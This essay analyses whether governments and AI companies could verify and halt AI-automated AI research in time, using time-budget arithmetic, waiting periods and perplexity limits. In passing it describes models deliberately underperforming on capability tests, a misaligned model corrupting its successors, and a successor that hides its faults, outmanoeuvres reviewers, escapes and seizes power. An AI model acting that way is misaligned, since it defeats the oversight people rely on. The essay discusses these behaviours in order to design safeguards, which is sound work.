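An international halt would require governments to check on companies in other countries, where they have no evaluators. Data centres are the easiest thing to check because they are large and use enormous amounts of electricity, and satellites can photograph them under construction. Only a few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so sales records help too. A government can therefore estimate a rival's computing power reasonably well without the rival's cooperation.

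A better algorithm may be a few pages of code, or an idea that one researcher can explain to another in a conversation. If it halves the computing power needed to train a certain model, the company can train that model on half as many chips, or use all of them to train a better one. The data centre looks the same from above in either case. A limit on computing power would also weaken over time, because each improvement would let companies build more capable models without exceeding it.

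A company can change what a known data centre does without any obvious sign outside. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, and total use in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. Somebody measuring the electricity supply would probably have missed the restriction.

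| Question | Evaluator inside the company | Foreign state without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the company have? | Yes, from its records | Roughly, from satellite images, power use and sales |
| Are the chips training a new model or running research agents? | Yes, from its records | Probably not |
| What can an unreleased model do? | Yes, by testing it | No |
| How much of the research does AI lead? | Approximately | Only what the company publishes |
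| Has the company found a better algorithm? | Usually, if its researchers cooperate | Perhaps later, from the models it releases |

Foreign inspectors could answer some of these questions if the company's government let them in. But an inspector who understands a new algorithm well enough to confirm that it works has also learned how to use it. A government would presumably be even less willing to show such an algorithm to a rival state than Anthropic was to publish what METR had seen.

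A foreign government can check a misuse threshold more easily than an automated research threshold, at least after a model's release. It can buy access to the model, or download it if the developer has published the weights, and run its own tests. The developer's safeguards may hide some of the model's abilities, and the government can't test a model that stays inside the company. Checking automated research would be harder because the government would need to see how the whole company works, not just test the model. A treaty that depends on foreign checks would therefore probably have to rely heavily on measuring computing power, which suits a limit on large training runs much better than a limit on how much of the research AI does.

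## How faster research shortens the time to verify and respond

Inspectors and governments don't work faster just because AI research does. A short calculation shows when a halt would come too late.

### A time budget for a halt

A plan for a halt can include a warning sign, a measurable condition below the danger threshold that leaves time to act. Whether it leaves enough time depends on four quantities:

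- G is the gap between the warning sign and the danger threshold, in months of progress at the old pace.
- m is the speed multiplier, or how many times faster than the old pace progress now runs.
- V is the number of months it takes to verify that the company has met the warning sign.
- R is the number of months it takes to agree on a halt and carry it out.

The company crosses the gap in G/m months, so a halt comes in time only if G/m is greater than V + R.

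The multiplier may also grow during the inquiry. If it starts at m0 and grows at a steady rate g per month, then after t months the company has made the equivalent of (m0/g)(e^(gt) − 1) months of progress at the old pace. This total reaches G after ln(1 + gG/m0)/g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the multiplier doubles every six months, g is about 0.116.

Suppose G is 12 months, V is two and R is three, so verifying and responding take five months in total. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real size of the gap.

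| Speed of progress | Months from warning sign to danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 12 | Seven months to spare |
| Twice the old pace | 6 | One month to spare |
| 2.4 times the old pace | 5 | Nothing to spare |
| Three times the old pace | 4 | One month too late |
| The old pace at first, then doubling every six months | 7.5 | Two and a half months to spare |
| Twice the old pace at first, then doubling every six months | 4.6 | About two weeks too late |

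If research keeps accelerating, a halt that would otherwise have come a month before the company reached the danger threshold comes two weeks after it. This is because the company moves faster as it nears the threshold, and by the time it gets there it is working at about 3.4 times its old pace.

Much larger speedups are possible in principle. Transformer cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. At 20 times the old pace, the company would cross a 12-month gap in 18 days, whereas METR's staff spent 11 weeks just looking at Anthropic's data.

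### Davidson's threshold and warning signs

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson proposed a trigger based on the speed of research before there was much acceleration to measure. He sets the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2023. He calls the proposal a rough research note and has limited confidence in its details.

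Suppose a company used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months. At three times the pace, it would do so every four months and need only an eighth as much after a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year with no extra computing power, though the company would start from a far more capable model. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to triple the pace, and that progress might soon speed up further.

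He wants the company to pause before then, when it sees either of two warning signs, unless it already has strong protections in place.

One sign that a company should pause is that its software progress has doubled in speed. The company must have made three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky run of discoveries would be less likely to trigger a pause, and he wants companies to measure progress every two months. If AI is very likely the reason, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough. If the company doesn't know the reason, it should pause temporarily while it finds out, so part of the verification happens with development already stopped.

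The other sign is that AI can do many research tasks by itself. This is meant to catch a sudden jump, such as from twice the old pace to three times. A company might choose ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them couldn't speed up progress much. A model that fails the test must be very unlikely to triple the pace, but the test doesn't have to predict the speed-up accurately. If a model passes and the company still doubts it would make much difference, the company pauses, lets a few employees use the model and measures the effect in a controlled trial. If it then decides to go ahead, it reviews that decision every month for six months and sets a new test.

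To continue past either sign, the company would need security that could keep out both a well-resourced state and its own best models. It would also need enough alignment work, isolation and monitoring to be sure that no misaligned model was corrupting its successors, and an outside body would have to approve major decisions, such as speeding up. Davidson gives somewhat lower priority to several other protections, including a limit on how fast the company may improve its models. He is least sure about a rule requiring the company to use at least twice as much internal AI labour on alignment as on capabilities. Both the speed limit and the alignment rule would have exceptions for a company falling behind a less cautious rival.

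Davidson's plan saves time because the company pauses itself, with no need for a treaty or for rivals to agree. But the 18-month measurement loses much of that time, because it averages recent fast progress with older, slower progress and so detects an acceleration late. The table shows the delay for a company that works at the old pace until month 0 and then accelerates steadily. The acceleration rates are invented, and the months are calculated as if measurement were continuous.

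| Time for speed to double | Reaches three times the old pace | 18-month sign appears | Six-month sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Month 38.0 | Month 32.6 | Month 27.0 |
| One year | Month 19.0 | Month 20.2 | Month 14.9 |
| Six months | Month 9.5 | Month 13.2 | Month 8.8 |

With slow acceleration, the 18-month sign gives a little over five months' notice, barely enough for a five-month response. If speed doubles every six months, the sign appears almost four months after the danger threshold, when the company is working at 4.6 times the old pace. The six-month version gives much earlier warning, but in the fastest case that is still only about three weeks' notice, which could pass between measurements taken every two months. The plan then depends on the test of research tasks, which has the weaknesses of any capability test, including the possibility that models deliberately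 do badly.

### When software progress feeds on itself

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Whether the multiplier keeps growing depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this question for a case where AI does all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

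In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this second pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months, so some limit that the example leaves out would have to apply before then.

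The pace of software progress depends on whether each doubling in capability takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times capability doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software becomes about 30 times as capable in just under a year. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Even when r is 0.7 and each doubling takes longer than the last, progress over that year is roughly as fast as in early 2025, when more and better chips also contributed. Eth and Davidson warn anyone planning a pause around the time of full automation to allow for this, because a very capable system would keep improving quickly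 for some time after a freeze on new chips.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the best-studied case, their central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8, for computer chess, to 3.5. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures omit some kinds of AI improvement. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers gained computing power every year, and the automated researchers in their scenario would not. The final range includes values at which progress would fade and values at which it would become explosive.

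Two practical limits could also slow progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, although better algorithms reduce the computation each test needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. Training a new model also takes months. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But a company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which leaves less for improving the models. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance of self-sustaining acceleration, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown.

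### Evidence that research is already speeding up

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. He sees far more internal evidence than most people, but his claim is a judgement rather than a measurement.

OpenAI makes a more modest claim, that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These changes are plausible, but they are mainly evidence of how much researchers rely on agents, and only indirect evidence of how fast the models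 improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures might suggest.

METR's November estimate that AI had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic is the strongest evidence, because it concerns the models' capabilities directly. It also continues a series of rising estimates. In August Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled its research speed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR's report. The report on a Haiku model, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, estimated about 1.7 times, rising to about 1.9 when more unreleased models were included. Some of the increase therefore comes from counting models that outsiders had not seen, and the estimates may not all measure exactly the same thing.

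Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse goes further, saying that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. Woodhouse's claim overstates the findings, because people at Anthropic still direct the research.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic has met Davidson's warning sign. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Davidson's baseline is 2020–23. If progress had already sped up by 2024, METR's figure understates the speedup since 2020–23. But METR measured overall capabilities, which also improve when a company trains on more chips, while Davidson's sign is based only on software progress.

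### Evidence that the feedback is still weak

A company can double its pace of research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define an acceleration as self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing power. They argue that full automation would not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

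Their test multiplies three quantities:

- how much software improves in response to more research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much useful research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves, which they put at about 6.5

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the middle quantity must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

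Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026, which is about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider even that an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

This reassuring result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

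In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the 9% and 15% figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam still expects very rapid progress and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In November, Naam added evidence from inside the companies. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that OpenAI's and Google's agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway progress. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks METR's findings put progress several months ahead of that scenario. Both could be right, because METR studied Anthropic and Naam had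 little data from that company. METR and Naam also measured different things, and a model's capabilities can improve quickly before it becomes reliable at messy work.

A shortage of computing power could limit acceleration at every company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If agents produce ideas faster than the company can test them, untested ideas will accumulate. Some algorithms also deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs, so they would help less if growth in computing power slowed. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

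So far these limits have not visibly slowed the leading companies. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic considered whether energy and chip shortages could stall progress, but thought it unlikely because it saw no sign of progress levelling off. METR's investigators also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

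Faster progress might also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think agents could become excellent at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while improving more slowly at other work. Such gains can run out quickly. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, more research can at most double its efficiency.

There is therefore a fairly strong case that at least one company has become much faster at research, but only a weak one that an explosion is already under way. The time budget depends mostly on how fast research moves, regardless of what sustains that speed. If the feedback is too weak to keep research accelerating, the table's constant speeds are more realistic than its growing ones, but twice the old pace still leaves only one month to spare. In the same example, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace would put the response anywhere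 from about four months early to one month late.

### What preparation can shorten

Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, says in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. Preparation can remove much of the delay in verifying and responding, though some of the delay comes from things nobody can speed up.

Much of V is spent getting access and deciding what to measure. Evaluators who already work inside a company can skip negotiating access and begin with records they know. Amodei makes embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. A company can also agree on a baseline in advance and publish the same measurement regularly. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has released figures on how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and has proposed using this to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly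 a model predicts text, so lower is better. The figure would be easy to compare over time, but it would miss improvements made after pretraining, which account for a growing share of progress.

Evaluators still have to wait for enough evidence to distinguish a trend from a few good months. A controlled trial takes as long as people take to do the tasks, and experts may interpret the same results differently, as they did at METR. If progress is twice as fast as before, METR's 11 weeks of access cover as much progress as about five months did earlier.

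Davidson's rule handles this uncertainty by stopping development when AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration, without waiting for proof. Setting the warning sign earlier also leads to an earlier stop. If G were 18 months instead of 12, the example plan would work at up to 3.6 times the old pace instead of 2.4. But an earlier sign would also cause more false alarms, because a company may reach it years before any danger or never get near the danger. After two unnecessary stops, governments may be slower to order a third.

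R includes a technical task and a political one. The technical task can be quick. After the July attack, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training, without needing anyone else's permission. Companies can practise such a shutdown and test the equipment beforehand.

Getting several companies to stop takes longer than getting one to stop. In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He expects some of this to need government support because of legal obstacles. Governments could save time in an emergency by giving companies advance legal permission to coordinate.

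### Steps of an international response

Amodei's third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. A halt that covers several countries would require a government to notify the others and share its evidence. The governments would then have to agree that the evidence is good enough, order their companies to stop, and confirm that everyone has stopped.

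Suppose this takes the three months in the earlier example, with two weeks for sharing evidence, six for negotiation, one for the orders and four for checks. If the governments had already agreed on the trigger and terms of a halt, negotiation might take only two weeks, which would cut R to about two months. If embedded evaluators also cut V from two months to one, the whole response would take three months, and the plan would work at up to four times the old pace. These numbers are invented, but they show that preparation could offset a good deal of acceleration.

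The first of these steps now has at least a basis. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between the two countries' presidents, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel should save time because officials would know whom to contact. It suits an event like the July attack, which had a date and a victim. Officials could disagree for months about whether a gradual increase in research speed was worth reporting, because it would have no clear date or victim.

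Drafting an agreement can't make a government decide to stop an industry it considers vital to its security. Governments could agree to an automatic halt, but they would have to trust the measurement that triggers it, and one might still refuse to stop when it was triggered. They would also need new ways to verify a halt, since satellite pictures can't show whether a data centre has stopped doing research. For a trigger based on research speed, these political and practical delays are probably the hardest part of R to shorten.

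### Why the deadline differs for misuse

With misuse, the deadline depends mainly on when people get the model and how widely it spreads. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and plans to release it in May, but testers find that it can help novices make a dangerous virus. Verifying this takes until July, so the company postpones the release. The delay in effect moves the deadline, because the model is no more dangerous in July than it was in March, provided that nobody has stolen it or misused it inside the company.

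Delaying the release of a model that does AI research doesn't postpone the deadline in the same way. If the company keeps using the model internally and its research runs at three times the old pace, it makes a year's worth of progress in those four months. The model under investigation may be out of date before the investigators finish.

However, faster research does affect misuse, because dangerous capabilities spread sooner. Suppose one company is nine months ahead of another that publishes its models for anyone to download. If both double their research speed, the second will reach the same dangerous ability four and a half months after the first. Software makers would then have half as long to fix their products, and health authorities half as long to improve their defences. The first company can postpone its own release, but it cannot control when the other releases its model.

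The time available to prepare for cyberattacks by agents can depend directly on the pace of research. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He bases this partly on the accelerating pace of development. A five-month response would finish one month before the low end of that range, but only if it began when he published the essay.

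## Whether a training halt fits the danger better than other limits

Even a timely halt is a poor choice if it leaves the danger in place, or if a milder response would have removed it. Three questions help compare the possible responses to a trigger: whether the response blocks the way the harm happens, whether a milder one would block it just as well, and whether it can take effect before the harm occurs.

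### Misuse and automated research under the same test

A training halt does little to prevent ordinary misuse. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital uses a model that already exists, and stopping the next model doesn't take that one away. Restricting release can keep a model from him with less disruption, and it works at once because the developer decides when customers get the model. A halt is more effective against theft, but good security would be a less drastic measure, so the case for a halt depends on whether the company can get its security ready before the training run ends.

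The answers change for automated research. Suppose a company finishes model A in January. It plans to use A immediately to design a successor, B, then start training B in April and release A in May. The table compares five rules, each in force from January.

| Rule | Can customers misuse A? | Can A help to design B? | Does training of B start in April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing A | No | Yes | Yes |
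| Training halt | Yes, from May | Yes | No |
| Ban on using A for research on more capable models | Yes, from May | No | Yes, but people and older models design it |
| 90-day wait before A does such research | Yes, from May | Only from April | Yes, mostly without A's help |
| Training halt and ban on such research | Yes, from May | No | No |

If the company only withholds model A from customers, A can still help develop its successor, B, on schedule. A training halt prevents this, which is the best reason to use one against the danger from automated research. A's ideas can't produce a more capable model until somebody trains one. If nobody trains B, A can't pass a fault on to it, and B can't take over the research and do it faster. Inspectors also only have to establish that the training run hasn't started, not how much of B's design came from A.

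### Why delaying release alone can backfire

A ban on release can also make the internal danger harder for outsiders to see. In its 2026 post *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

The argument starts from a scenario in which a model that does AI research builds a successor both able and inclined to take over, and the successor seizes power once the company releases it. The successor would get that inclination from the research model, before its release. A review just before release would be a weak defence, because a system that capable might hide its faults, outmanoeuvre its reviewers, or escape. It would also be so useful that the company would be under great pressure to release it anyway.

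Delaying release widens the gap between the models the company has and those anyone else has seen. Independent safety researchers have to study weaker models, and politicians form their views from products months out of date. METR's November findings support this, since Anthropic's speed-up was much clearer in its unreleased models. Public release also gives more people access to the most capable systems, which makes it harder for one company to build up a dangerous amount of power.

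In a footnote, the post suggests that companies should release models able to automate AI research before using them for it. This suggestion is harder to accept, because competitors could use the released model for their own research or train their models on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release.

Its answer on misuse is that delay probably helps in the near term, has unclear effects over the following years, and is probably harmful in the long run, because society gets less practice at defending itself. The near-term risk deserves some weight, since Anthropic disclosed in September that users had got around its controls in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Too little, too late*.

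A company faces a conflict if its model is dangerous both because people could misuse it and because it could automate AI research. Withholding the model from customers protects them from misuse but leaves them less informed about the research. Publishing test results for unreleased models would reduce this conflict, although people usually learn more from using a system than from reading its scores.

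### What a training halt leaves running

Under the training halt in the table, A can spend all of it improving B's design. Suppose better methods normally triple what a company can get out of its chips each year, and research agents double the pace of that progress. After a year-long halt, the company's methods would be nine times as efficient instead of three. Its first new training run, on the same chips, would be worth nine runs like the one it had postponed. Alaga and Schuett warned of such a jump in 2023, when only people were doing the research.

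Nine times is probably too high, because agents need to train small models to test their ideas, and the benefits of some ideas appear only in large runs. Extending the halt to small experiments would stop a lot of safety research and make compliance much harder for inspectors to check.

A limit on internal research use addresses this gap. It prevents A from working on more capable models, takes effect as soon as the company adopts it, and lets customers and safety researchers keep using A. But it is hard for outsiders to verify, and it doesn't stop people from designing B themselves. It also requires distinguishing safety research from other research, and the difference is often unclear. For example, an agent that finds a cheaper way to train a monitor may have found a cheaper way to train any model.

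Anthropic has now tried a small version of both limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work isn't far enough along by January. Anthropic has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

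The delay alone doesn't stop Anthropic's existing models from improving the methods for the postponed run. If research moves twice as fast as before, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve used to. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), dozens of technical staff have left Anthropic's main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. This should reduce that progress somewhat, but agents now do a good deal of the work those people used to do.

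Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of one model. By the AI Futures Project's standard, doing both is much better than only pausing release.

### A waiting period before a model does research

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build another.

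Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* explains that the delay starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Safety and security staff can use the model immediately. Global News sees the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the delay, and that even a limited one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

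The length of the wait matters a great deal if research becomes very fast. Suppose each model must wait W days before it can help build the next, which then takes T days to build. A company can produce at most 365/(W + T) generations a year.

| Days needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
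| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

Waits of 90, 60 and 14 days alone cap successive model generations at about 4, 6 and 26 a year. Anthropic's rule makes very little difference while building a model still takes half a year. It starts to matter when the work takes a few weeks or less, which is roughly how a control rod should behave. But 26 generations a year is an extremely high ceiling.

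OpenAI's rules give the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation. That step took about 20 weeks in 2024, a rate of 2.6 generations a year. A 90-day wait would cap progress at about 1.6 times that rate, and a 60-day wait at about 2.3 times. A 14-day wait would allow ten times the 2024 rate, double the pace at which OpenAI promises to halt development. These figures hold only if later generations are about as big a step as the one from o1 to o3.

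The longer version of the wait fits the danger of automated research better than any other proposed limit. It does for this danger what postponing a release does for misuse, because the model under investigation can't help train its own replacement while investigators work. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a 90-day wait would have been long enough, a 60-day wait would have needed an extension, and a 14-day wait would barely have let the review start.

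The wait still has three weaknesses:

- **Older models keep working.** A company can use every model that has already served its wait, and today's models already do a lot of research.
- **Nothing limits the size of a step.** A company could make fewer, larger improvements and stay within the cap.
- **A company might avoid finishing a model.** It could keep adjusting an existing system, with no single change large enough to start the clock. A law could prevent this by counting all the improvements since the last model that waited.

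### Amodei's power to block a training run

The waiting period is one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. Parekh summarises the other four, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as some bank supervisors do. Capability thresholds would block training or deployment of any model whose safety and security hadn't kept up with its capabilities.

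Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He opposes a general stop, but his outline would let an authority stop a particular training run. If every leading company failed the same threshold, the result would be a conditional halt.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is an objection to a unilateral pause, while his other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even to a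 worldwide one.

He makes a good case for using a slowdown to study current models. He argues that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Now they can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a halt should let safety researchers use the best existing models, because without them much of the extra time would be wasted.

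### Moving resources instead of stopping

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, proposes a different response. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from that research into other work. That work would either bring existing AI to more users and build new applications, or make further automation safer by improving the models or strengthening society's defences.

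Fist and colleagues want to avoid both a careless acceleration and a careless reaction to it, such as a ban on new data centres. They ask that any measure:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared risks never appear
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
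- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

They expect that research paced this way could still improve AI much faster than it improves today. A conditional threshold may also be easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown, because anyone who expects automation to stall should expect never to reach the threshold.

The plan addresses automated research quite directly, since agents can't do much without computing power. Its weakness is that it relies on "incentives" without specifying them fully. Fist and colleagues set no thresholds and don't settle how the government would persuade a company to give up its most valuable research. Resources may not move to safety on their own, since most of the computing power that OpenAI freed by restricting work on Astra went to other models.

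When the trigger is misuse, only the half of the plan that strengthens defences makes sense. The other half, using more computing power to serve customers, would be a mistake. If a model can help novices make a virus, this puts that help within reach of more people. The two triggers therefore need separate responses.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI prefers a limit on model capability. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in the 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to go beyond certain perplexity scores until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

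Language models process text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a large body of text that the model hasn't seen, and the perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

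Pachocki bases his case on the abilities OpenAI's models gained as their scores fell, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, the models became very strong in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to answer open mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could start coming rapidly as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve.

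The measure has an important advantage for automated research. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as saying that it could work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", so nobody has to decide whether a person or an agent found an improvement. Developers can also track the score during pretraining, so they could stop a run at the limit without waiting for months of tests on the finished model.

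Pachocki admits four flaws, and they are serious:

- **Scores from different companies aren't comparable.** Developers test on different data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which competitors can't use.
- **The score doesn't correspond to any particular task.** A limit at 0.7 would be partly a guess about which dangers lie beyond it.
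- **It leaves out improvements made after pretraining.** Reasoning in steps makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- **Nobody knows the lowest possible score.** Suppose it is 0.6. Going from 1.0 to 0.8 then removes half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of what remains. Smaller and smaller steps on the scale would mean the same relative gain, which makes it hard to space the limits sensibly.

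Leaving out later improvements may be the worst of these problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. He also reports that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

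Cotra, of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric to base limits on. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's head of AI says companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy on 30 November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The limits would change as safeguards and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants rivals to share them partly because it lost ground by pausing in September, with no way of knowing what the others were doing.

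This amounts to a conditional training halt with a stated purpose. Its first condition, that people can monitor a model well enough, suits automated research, because agents whose work people can't follow shouldn't be designing their successors. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify how such a milestone would be measured or who would check. The proposal also leaves the same gap as any training halt, because a company that stopped at the limit could still improve its model after pretraining and use it to prepare for when the limit moved.

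### The case for a ban

Some critics think these measures are too weak. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, calls Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

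The arithmetic supports Yoon, because the 90-day wait by itself would allow more generations a year than companies produced in 2024. The agency can extend the wait, and the thresholds can block training altogether, but these powers would help only if the agency used them against some of the most valuable companies in the world.

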